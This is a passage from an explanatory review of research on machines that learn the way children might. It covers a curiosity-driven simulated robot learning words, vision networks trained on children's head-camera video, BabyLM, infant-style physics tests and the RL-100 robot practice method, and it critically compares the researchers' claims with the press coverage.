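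A prediction that other theories don't make would be better evidence, like the posture effects that Morse's iCub model predicted and infants then showed. The evidence on children's curiosity is mixed so far. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in a game similar to Minecraft. The children's progress correlated more closely with the variety of situations they visited and their influence over the game than with information gain, a measure of how new their experiences were. The crane's curiosity is closest to information gain, though the calculation differs between the two studies. These are only correlations, and the children were much older than toddlers.

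### What the press made of it

OIST's announcement, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, quotes Theodore Tinker as saying that the curious robots reach "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language" in half the time. Digital Trends' *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* dropped "appears" and attributed the claim of genuine understanding to the study. The newspaper Alto Adige's article *Nei robot la curiosità è il motore che accelera l'apprendimento* reported that the robots' performance followed a U-shaped curve, exactly as in children.

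The paper's claims are much more modest. Tinker and colleagues write that the resemblance to infant language development "remains limited". Their robot doesn't spend months looking and moving before its first word, or go through a stage of single words. It can't ask questions, and nobody shares its attention or adjusts to what it can do. The researchers describe its learning as relatively slow and present the model as a simplified testbed. Jun Tani, who led the work, says in the announcement that the robots are not thinking like children.

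Tinker also calls the match with how children handle exceptions a complete surprise. That seems inconsistent with the paper, which lists the U-shaped curve among its five hypotheses and cites the older networks that produced one.

Some of the coverage was careful. Digital Trends noted that the robots don't understand language the way people do. Herald Business pointed out that the robots' world was small and that they needed many trials, but it wrongly implied that the researchers had reversed the commands in general, when they had swapped only two.

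Exaggerated reports about machines go back at least a century. In 1912 two American engineers built a wheeled device that steered towards light using only a simple connection between its light sensors and motors. Oudeyer recounts that the press described it as thinking and as having nearly superhuman intelligence.

### Was it playing?

Midway through training, the curious robots sometimes ignored their commands and knocked things over. No instruction mentions doing this, but the researchers programmed a reward for observations that change the forward model's guesses, and knocking over a pole is a good way to earn it. The reward gave touch and arm position a weight of 1, against 0.03 for vision, though those weights may partly make up for differences in scale between the senses. Digital Trends's claim that nobody had programmed the behavior overlooks this reward.

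The play-like episodes may also have had less effect than the coverage suggests. Herald Business reported that experience from this phase drove the improvement in the second half of training. The study shows that the curiosity reward sped up learning, but the researchers did not remove the episodes separately to measure their effect.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, propose a more demanding test based on four signs of play from classic works on the subject: the player makes up rules, repeats activities with variations, engages in make-believe, and pursues goals for their own sake. The crane shows no sign of rules or make-believe. It might meet the last criterion, because knocking things over did not help it carry out its current command. The curiosity reward does not rule this out, since a child's enjoyment is also a reward, which evolution built in. "Exploration"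 is probably a more accurate word than "play" for what the crane does.

Cloos and colleagues found a stronger case in a very different machine, a language-model agent. They gave it a simulated body on an island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and assigned it no task. Over thirty hours, thirteen such agents built towers, drew shapes with the blocks, and staged games of basketball and bowling. One agent counted fifty juggling catches in a row, then found that the blocks had never really left its grip, so it cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules.

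The agents' earlier activity also helped when the researchers later set them a goal. Agents with thirty hours of experience put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, while newcomers put 3.5 there. The knowledge was in the agents' written notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of one trick for making extra blocks, an agent that had built six towers built only two. Some notes were false and hurt performance. One agent had recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that belief was gone.

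This is play by the four signs, but its origin is less clear. The agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file, but the underlying model had still learned from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which describes people playing. The crane was not trained on any human writing, so its behaviour is simpler but also easier to explain.

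### Who sets the goals

Curiosity affects how the crane practises, but people set its goals. The researchers wrote the commands, defined success for each verb in exact distances and numbers of steps, and chose how much weight to give each kind of surprise. Oudeyer's robot dog had no commands to obey, but engineers still chose falling prediction error as its measure of progress. Cloos and colleagues point out that curiosity methods in general still rely on an engineered signal to define progress.

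ANR, the French research funding agency, describes later systems from Oudeyer's group that pick their own goals, practise them and build up a repertoire of skills, including on real robots. The designers still choose the space of possible goals and the rule for choosing among them.

A robot that chooses all its own goals might become very good at things nobody wants. *From Language to Drives* proposes a compromise in which a person says what they want, perhaps with a picture, and a language model asks questions until the person confirms its interpretation. Other models turn the confirmed request into "missions", such as having an object in the hand, and write a formula for each whose value falls to zero when the robot completes it. The robot then works out its own smaller goals and skills. This seems sensible for a household robot, but it gives up the idea that the robot's purposes should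 come entirely from its own development.

### The six questions

The designers built in less than usual. The crane had no ready-made movements like the robot dog's biting, so it had to discover how to push and touch. But the designers did give it words already separated and coded, a separate network for each sense, and a tutor that, unlike any child's, never mislabelled anything.

The robot trained for 60,000 trials, or about 1,000 for each trained command. Each trial had up to 30 steps, for a total of up to 1.8 million. After every trial, the program also trained on 32 stored ones. Tinker and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants of 10 to 11 months generalized from four words under favourable conditions. Those infants already had almost a year of experience, so the contrast is less extreme than it sounds, but it is still hard to call the robot's learning efficient.

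The skills carried over to commands the robot had never been given, subject to the reservations about feedback and two-object scenes. One network also handles sight, touch, movement and language together, the breadth that developmental roboticists have been asking for. But each of these is tiny in scale, and the language consists of 17 words in a fixed order.

The crane cannot keep learning without engineers. Its word code has 18 slots, including one for silence, and all are in use, so engineers would have to rebuild part of the network before the crane could learn a new word such as "orange". The program stores only the latest 256 trials, and nobody tested whether the crane would keep its old skills while learning new words.

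No one has shown that the method works outside a simulator, either. Using ten robots with different random starts was good practice, as was releasing the training records, network weights and programs in the data set *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"*. Other researchers could repeat the simulations fairly easily, but none appear to have done so yet. A trial with a real robot would be much harder, because the robot would have to drive into objects tens of thousands of times and someone would have to keep putting them back.

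## Vision models trained on what children saw

The simulated crane needed 60,000 trials to learn 17 words, but its world was so simple that this number is hard to compare with a child's experience. Egocentric video, recorded by cameras that children wear on their heads, allows a more direct comparison because it shows roughly what the child saw. If a network trained on this video gains an ability that children have, a child's experience contains enough information for a machine to learn it. If the network fails, either the information is missing or the learning method is poor.

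### The gap between a child and a large model

The gap is widest for language. Large language models train on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times more language than a child hears, according to *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026), a profile of the psychologist Chen Yu. If a child hears 100 million words while growing up, a model trains on one to ten trillion. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) also puts the usual training text at trillions of words.

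The gap is smaller for vision. At ten waking hours a day, a child has been awake for about 11,000 hours by the age of three. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a network that learns by predicting parts of videos, on more than a million hours, about 90 times as many.

Hours are a crude measure, though, because internet videos show deserts, kitchens and football matches, while a toddler may see the same sofa for weeks. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods learn much less from video of what children saw than from curated pictures. They suggest that blur, objects blocking each other and a lack of variety may be the cause.

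### Learning words from one child's recordings

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network turned each video frame and each transcribed utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if they came from the same moment and less similar if they did not, a method called contrastive learning.

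To test a word such as "ball", the researchers gave the network four pictures and checked which one it matched best to the word. The network picked the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the frames and utterances before training, the network did little better than guessing, so the original network had learned from the pairing of sights and words.

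This is good evidence that a learner can pick up some first nouns without built-in rules for learning words. But the test covered only 22 words and used pictures from the same child's recordings. On pictures of single objects from other sources, the network was right only about 35% of the time. It also received transcribed speech, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

### Language models on child-sized text

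The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, measures how much language a network can learn from about as many words as a child gets. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In 2025 the organizers capped training in the larger category at one billion words, counting repeats. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that repeating the same text dozens of times would be unlike childhood.

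The training text still only loosely resembles the language children hear. Only 29 million of the 100 million words in the standard collection are speech to children. Another 26 million come from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses sentence pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A network gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 competition would add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best scores on tests of this kind in early May 2026 as 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. When researchers created BLiMP, individual people agreed with its English answer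 key about 89% of the time.

A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but that does not seem to be enough for some of the abilities that make large language models useful. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the entries with written prompts, but concluded that networks trained on so little text could not reliably learn from a prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits needed for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a four-year-old, who can already follow a new instruction, has heard.

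Some results also fit poorly with the idea that machines should learn as children do. Arranging the text from easy to hard was the most popular approach in 2025, but the most effective entries changed the network's design or the training procedure. According to *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), participants have found that some child-like text lowers scores on standard tests. This may be because adults often talk to small children about things in front of them, so the words lose much of their meaning without the scene.

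Edman and Fraser's entry ranked first in the 2026 multilingual track when they submitted it. They used a large language model to summarize and translate the training text, which worked well. But that model had learned from far more language than any child hears, so the entry is weak evidence about what a model can learn from a child's amount of experience.

### Predicting one frame from another

Aw and colleagues tried to get several visual abilities at once by training their Zero-shot World Model on BabyView, a collection of 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. Most of the children were between about five months and three years old, and about 100 hours came from older children at a preschool. At ten waking hours a day, the collection amounts to about three months of experience.

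"Zero-shot" means that the network gets no training and no examples for the tasks in the tests. Its only training is a guessing game with pairs of frames. The program takes two frames, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, and cuts each into 1,024 square patches. The network receives all of the first frame but only a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and has to predict the rest:

predicted f₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

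loss = average of (f₂ − predicted f₂)²

Here f₁ and f₂ are the frames and Ψ is the network. The average covers the hidden patches of the second frame. If a pixel has a true brightness of 200 and the network predicts 180, the squared error is 20² = 400. Nobody has to label the video, because it already contains the correct pixel values.

A hundred scattered patches of the second frame are too few to show what a mug looks like, so the network has to get the mug's appearance from the first frame, which it sees much more of. But one or two patches can be enough to show that the mug has moved to the left. The researchers tested this on 100 internet clips, scoring only patches that they never revealed. Revealing 1% of the second frame reduced the network's error by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%.

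### Finding an object by imagining a push

A network that predicts frames does not directly report where the objects are. Aw and colleagues get this information by making a small change to the input and measuring how the prediction changes. They call the steps perturb, compare and aggregate. To find a mug in a photograph of a table, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Perturb: use the photograph as the first frame. In the second frame, show one patch of the mug 30 pixels to the right of its real position. Also show the corners of the photograph unchanged, which indicates that the camera has not moved.
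2. The network predicts the rest of the second frame. During training, the parts of a solid thing nearly always moved together, so the network predicts the whole mug 30 pixels to the right and the table where it was.
3. Compare: measure how far each point has moved between the photograph and the imagined scene. The handle may have moved 29 pixels, the rim 31 and the tablecloth 1.
4. Aggregate: keep the points that moved more than a set distance. Repeat the imagined push in eight directions and combine the results into an outline of the mug.

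Step 3 uses the same method on a smaller scale. The program runs the network twice, once with a white dot added to one point in the first frame and once without it. The point has moved to the place where the two predictions differ most.

The program also tracks points to estimate depth. It compares two pictures taken side by side, like the views from a person's two eyes, and measures how far each point shifts between them, since nearby points shift more. For simple physics, the program gives the network a hand's new position, and the network predicts what happens to the objects the hand touches.

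### How well it works

The network has two sizes, 170 million and one billion adjustable weights. The table lists the smaller one's scores first. The researchers trained another pair on about 7,000 hours of much more varied video to show how much better the same design performs with such training. The last column gives the best result from a system that had the same kind of input but learned from labelled examples.

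| Task | Score | Children's video | Varied video | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Points placed correctly | 61.6%, 65.0% | 71.3%, 74.0% | 62.5% |
| Depth | Pairs of points in the right order | 94.2%, 89.3% | 98.1%, 96.1% | 100% |
| Objects | Overlap with the true outline | 49.6%, 50.0% | 52.2%, 61.0% | 62.2% |
| Physics | Predictions closer to the outcome than to the starting picture | 94%, 95% | 98%, 100% | None available |

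These are impressive results for a network that nobody trained on the tasks. The same network supports all four abilities, and they carry over to test pictures from street scenes, robot laboratories and other places that a child's head camera rarely records.

However, several of the comparisons are less favourable to the networks trained on children's video than they look. In the motion test, every system received only two frames, and the rival system CoTracker3 scored 58.0%. With a whole video, its normal input, it scores 74.5%. In the object test, DINOv3, a network that learns from still pictures, scored slightly lower than the networks trained on children's video when the image size was the same (48.4%), but it scored 56.8% with images that had four times as many pixels.

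The depth test had only 103 pictures, so the 95% confidence interval for the network's score of 94.2% runs from about 88% to 97%. People scored 84.5%, but they saw one picture of each scene while the network had two.

The physics test results need the most caution. The test has 100 pairs of pictures, 20 for each of five situations, such as pushing one object into another or moving the bottom object of a stack. The score covers the whole picture, so a network that moved the hand correctly but left the object behind might still pass. Aw and colleagues also report a stricter measure that avoids this problem. For the object that the hand moved, the larger network's prediction was within 50% of the true movement in 91% of cases. It did worst when one object supported another, at 83% to 84%. These results are better evidence that the network had learned some physics than the near-perfect scores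 are.

### One child's life, in order

The researchers also trained the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on video from 34 children. This matters because a real child can learn only from what they see themselves.

Ordinary training mixes early and late recordings, which a child cannot do. In another experiment, Aw and colleagues cut the single child's video into ten-second clips and showed them to networks once, in order of the child's age, shuffling clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. The networks again did about as well as with ordinary training. This is encouraging, because many networks forget early material as training continues. But the task of predicting a frame never changed, and a home with a 30-month-old looks much like the same home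 with a 9-month-old. Learning a series of different skills without forgetting any is harder.

The order in which the abilities appeared during training is hard to compare with a baby's timetable because, as the researchers warn, it depends partly on the tests. Depth reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of the training, physics after 8.7%, motion after 17.4% and object-finding after 69.8%. But the procedure for depth relies on the procedure for motion, so depth cannot really have come first. The depth test is probably easier, because getting two distances in the right order does not require measuring either precisely.

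### What made the difference

Two control conditions help to explain the results. In one, the researchers hid 90% of both frames during training, instead of 90% of the second frame only. In the other, they replaced the perturbing procedure with simple matching, which finds the patch in the second frame whose internal representation is most like the original patch's.

| | Motion | Objects |
|---|---|---|
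| Normal training, perturbing | 61.6% | 49.6% |
| Normal training, matching | 52.6% | 41.7% |
| Both frames mostly hidden, perturbing | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Both frames mostly hidden, matching | 34.4% | 37.9% |

Special training and perturbing the input both clearly help with motion. For objects, the special training adds less than two points when the program perturbs the input, so most of the benefit comes from the procedure that the researchers wrote. The paper also reports depth scores for these conditions, but they are hard to compare because, judging by the percentages, the scores for perturbing seem to come from 103 pictures and those for matching from 164.

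For comparison, Aw and colleagues trained a version of V-JEPA 2, a model with a different design, on the same 868 hours of children's video. It scored 37% on the physics test, while Meta's original version scored 96%. So the children's video did contain the information, but V-JEPA 2's method failed to extract it in a form the test could detect. The two designs need different scoring rules, so the exact size of the gap between them is uncertain.

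### The comparison with brains

The researchers compared the networks with brains using recordings from people in brain scanners and from electrodes in macaque monkeys, taken while the people and monkeys looked at still pictures. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the brain's response to each picture from the network's activity. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the noise in the recordings allows.

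For the higher visual areas, the two networks trained on children's video averaged 0.97 and 1.01. In every network compared, early layers matched early visual areas best and deeper layers matched later areas, so this pattern is little evidence that a particular network sees as a brain does. The version of V-JEPA 2 that failed the physics test, with a score of 37%, matched the brain almost as well, at 0.96. A good match is therefore weak evidence of human-like understanding.

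Switching the training data from varied video to video of what children saw reduced V-JEPA 2's average score for the higher areas by 10.4%, but the new network's by only about 2%.

### What the network cannot do

The network receives two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot represent a ball that rolled under a sofa ten seconds ago. Aw and colleagues left object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, out of their physics test because they think it mainly tests memory. That is reasonable for an experiment on motion, but a household robot would need to remember things it can no longer see.

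It also learned no words. It can outline a mug but cannot connect it with the word "mug" or with cups of other shapes. Vong's network did learn words, but it could not outline objects or predict motion. Nobody has yet built a single system that learns both kinds of ability from a child's recordings.

Its predictions blur when the future is uncertain because it is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a white ball on a black floor is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will have a brightness of 200 if the ball goes there and 0 if it does not. Predicting 200 gives an error of 0 half the time and 200² = 40,000 the other half, or 20,000 on average. Predicting 100 always gives an error of 100² = 10,000. Training therefore favours predicting a grey smear on both sides over a ball on one side, even though the smear never occurs.

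Each new ability needs a new procedure, and so far researchers have written them all. Aw and colleagues compare the procedures to prompts for a language model, which are instructions rather than examples. The comparison is fair as a definition of "zero-shot", but a procedure is harder to write than a prompt, which anyone can type in a minute. To have the network judge whether a tower will fall, someone has to work out which patches to move and what to measure.

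Finally, the network is a passive learner with no body, so it never chooses where to look or what to pick up. Yu's research suggests that this matters. He and his colleagues had parents and toddlers wear eye trackers while reading a picture book together, and Oppenheimer reports that toddlers learned words more efficiently when they did the pointing themselves. Yu thinks children's actions help create the right information to learn from.

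The network's success does not refute this, because the children who wore the cameras did act. They turned towards interesting things, walked up to them and held them in front of their faces, and the network learned from the resulting video. The experiment shows that a machine can learn a lot about motion and objects without acting, if someone else has done the exploring. A robot could learn from such video before it moves, which would greatly reduce wear on its motors, but it would still have to learn how its own movements change what it sees.

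### Did the researchers build in the knowledge?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much babies know about objects from the start. Nativists such as Elizabeth Spelke argue that babies begin with some core knowledge, for example that an object holds together as it moves. Empiricists think babies learn this from experience.

Both sides have evidence. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that newly hatched chicks that had never seen one thing hide another looked for a missing object behind a screen large enough to conceal it. But four-month-old babies seem to see two rod ends moving together behind a block as a single rod, while newborns do not seem to.

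Aw and colleagues take a position in between. They suggest that evolution may supply the network's design, the way it learns and the short procedures that extract motion, depth and objects. The network would then learn from experience how things look and move. They say their results challenge the stronger nativist view that concepts such as "object" are innate.

The procedures make that conclusion less certain. The one for finding objects treats whatever moves together as one object, which is very close to what Spelke thinks babies know from birth. A nativist could reply that the procedure yields the concept of an object only because the researchers built it in. An empiricist could answer that the procedure contains no information about mugs or tables, and would find nothing if the network had not learned which patches tend to move together. Both points are correct, since the network learned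 which patches move together but the researchers supplied the idea that such patches form an object.

The children's ages are a bigger problem for the claim about babies. BabyView's recordings begin at about five months, and the single child's at nine. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported that five-month-olds already expect a hidden object to continue to exist. The children therefore probably had some of the knowledge in question when recording began, and it may have guided where they looked. Recordings from the first weeks of life would be a fairer test.

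The dispute matters less to engineers, because they can build in whatever works. A programmer would have to write far less for a few short procedures than to describe every kind of object. Engineers need to know whether the list of procedures stays short as the abilities become more complex.

### How researchers test for surprise

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman used a method called violation of expectation. They showed babies a screen that swung back like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box or kept going through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the second, impossible event, which the researchers took as a sign of surprise.

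The method suits learners who cannot talk, but looking time is indirect evidence. Babies also look longer at things for other reasons, such as novelty, so a good experiment needs a control condition that rules out those reasons.

Machines have no looking time, so researchers measure how wrong their predictions are. They show a network two videos that are the same except that one contains an impossible event, and calculate

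surprise score = prediction error for the impossible video − prediction error for the possible video

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) assumes that if a network's predictions follow real physics, its errors should be smaller for possible events than for impossible ones. The score is the error for the impossible event minus the error for the possible one, so errors of 0.30 and 0.25 give a score of 0.05. Any positive score counts as a correct answer, so guessing is right half the time.

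### How machines do on these tests

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published PLATO, a network that learned from about 28 hours of computer-generated video. Its prediction error rose during several kinds of impossible event, such as objects vanishing or passing through each other. Networks that did not represent objects separately did much worse. But the researchers had given PLATO the outline of every object in each frame, so it did not have to discover that the world contains objects.

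Later networks learned without the outlines. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed that V-JEPA could tell possible from impossible events in several tests after learning only to predict ordinary videos. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a fairly simple network also detected a crude violation of physics, as its prediction error rose consistently when objects jumped to random places in three simulated environments.

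Harder tests have produced much worse results. *IntPhys 2* (2025) covers four things that young children come to understand about objects: they continue to exist, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through each other. It uses realistic computer-generated scenes, some with a moving camera. Most networks scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were nearly perfect. The human scores do not show that a baby would pass, because experiments with babies usually use a few plain objects on a small stage.

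A correct answer can also be misleading, because the surprise measured in a network may come from the wrong part of the video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured surprise only there. They tested four V-JEPA networks, two trained on video of what children saw and two on large collections of ordinary video.

One model had learned from SAYCam, a collection of head-camera recordings from three children. On videos that tested whether objects move along unbroken paths, it was right about 80% of the time by the usual measure. When Xu and Cai counted only the parts of the picture where something impossible happened, its score fell to 54%, because much of its apparent success had come from irrelevant parts. With the same change, the score of a network trained on two million ordinary videos rose from about 68% to 73%.

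They also tested an early version of a network trained on BabyView, using 150 pairs of videos from the tests DeepMind created for PLATO. The network was right on 66 pairs by the usual measure and 71 by the stricter one, both slightly worse than guessing. The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs. Further training brought only modest gains. None of the four networks reached 50% on tests of whether moving objects keep their direction.

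Scores below 50% may arise because motion is hard to predict. If an object moves in the possible video and wrongly disappears in the impossible one, the possible video contains more motion and can produce the larger prediction error. Xu and Cai suggest a similar explanation for one of their examples but have not tested it. A network with no understanding of objects could therefore fail a test, or pass a badly designed one, just because of how much movement each video contains.

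*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* suggests that video alone may not be enough, because a V-JEPA network trained on SAYCam did poorly on IntPhys 2. That may be true, since babies also touch, drop and throw things. But according to Xu and Cai, the network's whole training amounted to only about 260 hours. Aw and colleagues also got much more physics out of children's video by changing the learning method, so the failure of one kind of network does not establish that the information is missing from the video.

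There is less evidence about general models such as chatbots that accept pictures. On the depth test, GPT-4o scored 65.0%, Gemini 1.5 scored 64.1% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.5%, well below the 84.5% that people scored with a single picture. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and IntPhys 2 dates from the middle of 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

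Comparing a chatbot with a baby is also difficult. The chatbot usually has to say in words which video is impossible, while the baby only has to look. Many general models examine just a few frames per second of a video, so they may miss a brief violation. A chatbot can also answer correctly because it has read that solid objects do not pass through each other, without being able to predict where a real ball will go, which a robot would need to do.

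## Robots that practise a task until it is reliable

A network that can predict where a mug will go still has to learn how to pick it up. Most robots that learn physical skills do so by copying people, and some then improve by practising. RL-100, a training method developed mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, uses both steps. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *RL-100* that their robots succeeded in all 1,000 trials. The news site Infobae described the process as an imitation of the way children learn.

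The robots did eight tasks. They pushed a T-shaped block into a slot, slid a small curling stone into bowling pins, poured nuts from a cup, unscrewed a nut from a bolt, folded towels and folded cardboard boxes. In the other two tasks, which were parts of making orange juice, they put half an orange on the juicer and removed it after squeezing.

### How the training works

The first stage is imitation. A person steers the robot through the task with a headset that tracks their hands or, for the block and the bowling, with a joystick. A network called a diffusion policy then learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. In training, the program adds random noise to the recorded movements, and the network learns to recognize the noise. To act, the network starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until a movement is left. This method works well when demonstrations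 differ, because the network can pick one way past an obstacle instead of averaging two.

In the second stage the robot tries the task itself, and for every task except the block a person presses a key when it succeeds. The program stores successes and failures and estimates how much better each action was than what the robot usually does in that situation. This number is the action's advantage, A. The program then adjusts the policy to increase

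min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, and gripping a towel by its corner has an advantage of 1. Making that grip 20% more likely raises the score from 1 to 1.2. Making it twice as likely still gives 1.2, so the program has no reason to change the policy that much on the strength of a few attempts. RL-100 applies this formula to every noise-removing step.

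Even small changes can make a policy worse, so the program checks each one. It uses a learned model of what follows each action to predict how well the new policy would do, and keeps the old policy unless the predicted score rises by at least 5%. For example, a policy with a predicted score of 40 would be replaced only by one with a predicted score of at least 42. The check is quick and safe because the robot doesn't move, but the prediction can be wrong. The robot then makes more attempts, the network learns by imitation from the enlarged collection, and the cycle repeats.

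In the third stage, the program learns only from new attempts on the real robot, to remove rare failures. In bowling, the robot needed about 190 of these attempts before it succeeded consistently.

| Stage | Attempts | Hours | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by people | 1,004 | 15.5 | 67.8% |
| Practice, learning from stored attempts | 4,573 | 54.6 | 91.8% |
| Practice, learning from fresh attempts | 3,223 | 42.5 | 100% |

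The attempts and hours are totals for all eight tasks, and the hours come to about 113. Lei and colleagues give a total of under 100 hours, which matches their figures only if box folding is left out. They seem to have added box folding later, since Lei (2025), in *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning*, reported seven tasks and 900 successes, and the *RL‑100* project page lists box folding as new.

Practice clearly helped, but it is uncertain how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because the improved policies were also trained on far more data than the imitation-only policies. A policy trained just to imitate the successful practice attempts would have been a useful control.

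### What 1,000 successes prove

A robot that succeeds 1,000 times in a row may still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.3%, so the record rules out a failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a household robot that handled objects 100 times a day would fail about twice a week.

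The 0.3% figure is also an average over very different tests. The 1,000 trials cover eight tasks and two versions of the policies, a slower one (450 trials) and a faster one that produces a movement in a single step (550 trials). Towel folding accounts for 300 of them. The fast towel policy succeeded in all 250 of its trials, which rules out a failure rate above 1.2%. Most of the other policies had only 50 trials each, so even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 5.8%.

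These results apply only to the conditions tested. Lei and colleagues placed the objects at random within marked areas, and the two corners of the crumpled towel that the robot had to grasp were always visible at the start. They did not test the fast version on removing the squeezed orange because they considered the robot's fast movements unsafe in such a tight, slippery space.

The juice robot also served passers-by in a shopping centre for about seven hours without a failure. This is better evidence than another day in the laboratory, because the researchers had not trained the robot in the shopping centre. However, they don't report how many oranges it handled, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The robot pressed the juicer's lever by replaying a movement that someone had recorded by guiding its arm, so it did not learn that part of the job through practice. No other laboratory is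 known to have repeated any of these tests.

### A separate policy for each task

Lei and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the eight tasks, using several combinations of arms and hands. They list transfer between tasks within a single policy as future work. The towel policy cannot pour, and its training did not make pouring easier to learn.

The researchers also chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. For the block task, they wrote a formula that rewarded the robot for moving the block closer to the right position and penalized it for jerky movements and for leaving the block still. Unlike the simulated crane, these robots received no reward for curiosity.

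The skills carried over to variations of the same task. Without further training, the pouring robot succeeded in 90% of trials with water instead of nuts, and the towel robot folded towels of an unfamiliar shape in 80%. The box robot succeeded in 90% of trials with unfamiliar cardboard shapes at awkward angles. With a new container, the pouring robot succeeded in only 60% of trials, even after extra training. All these scores are multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of 26%.

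### Did RL-100 learn like a child?

Lei, one of the researchers, likens the method to a child who learns to walk with a parent's help and then practises alone. The comparison fits the order of the stages, but a child who falls over usually gets up and tries again. For the robot, Lei says, putting everything back for the next attempt remains a bottleneck.

Infobae took the analogy further, but wrongly said that the robot first observes people, as children observe adults. People moved the robot itself, much as a parent holds a child's hand to guide a pencil. Learning by watching is harder, because the learner has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect as someone else's.

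Most of Infobae's numbers match the paper, including the eight tasks, the 1,000 trials and the seven hours. It was wrong about the robot opening jars, probably because it misunderstood the nut and bolt. It also reported that the robot matched or beat the speed of expert human operators. Lei and colleagues make a similar claim about several tasks, but they directly compare speeds for only one, the block. In the same time, the robot succeeded 20 times, an expert 17 times and a beginner 13 times. Both people were steering the robot, so the result doesn't show that the robot was faster than a person using their hands. In bowling, the robot succeeded in 25 out of 25 attempts, and five people succeeded in 14 out of 25 between them.

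### Models that learn many tasks

Vision-language-action models are meant to provide the breadth that RL-100 lacks. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations. Each demonstration combines camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and the operator's movements. Some models divide each joint's range of movement into a few hundred steps and predict the steps one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Others have an extra part that turns random numbers into a short series of smooth movements, as a diffusion policy does.

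One model can then perform many tasks with the same weights, and its training on web data can fill gaps in the demonstrations. Even if no operator picked up a toy dinosaur in the demonstrations, the model may still recognize one and grasp it like other toys of that size.

The clearest test of such a model is whether it works in a home that was not in its training data. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tried its model pi0.5 in a few such homes, where it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms but often made mistakes. Its successor, *π∗₀.₆* (2026), also learns from its own experience. The company reports that it folded laundry in real homes and that practice roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company ran all these tests itself, and there appears to be no independent evaluation of a 2026 model in unfamiliar homes.

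Older independent tests were less favourable. In 2025 a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania tried an open version of pi0 on its own robot in more than 300 trials, and on average the robot got less than halfway through a task. Newer models are better, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still describes reliable generalization as a central challenge. General language-model agents have matched or beaten trained policies on many of the same benchmarks.

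*Self-Improving Robot Policy with Compositional World Model* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language-action models remain brittle in tasks that involve a lot of contact or fast movement, because small errors can build up into failures. For example, a robot that cannot correct its mistakes and gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task 95% of the time.

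Several groups are therefore adding practice to these broad models. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robotics company Humanoid says that it runs reinforcement learning around the clock on real two-armed robots, and that success rises with training time along the same curve that led to 100% in simulation. It expects more robot time alone to close the remaining gap. That is possible, but the last failures are the slowest to remove because they are rare. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts to produce ten failures to learn from.

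### The shortage of robot data

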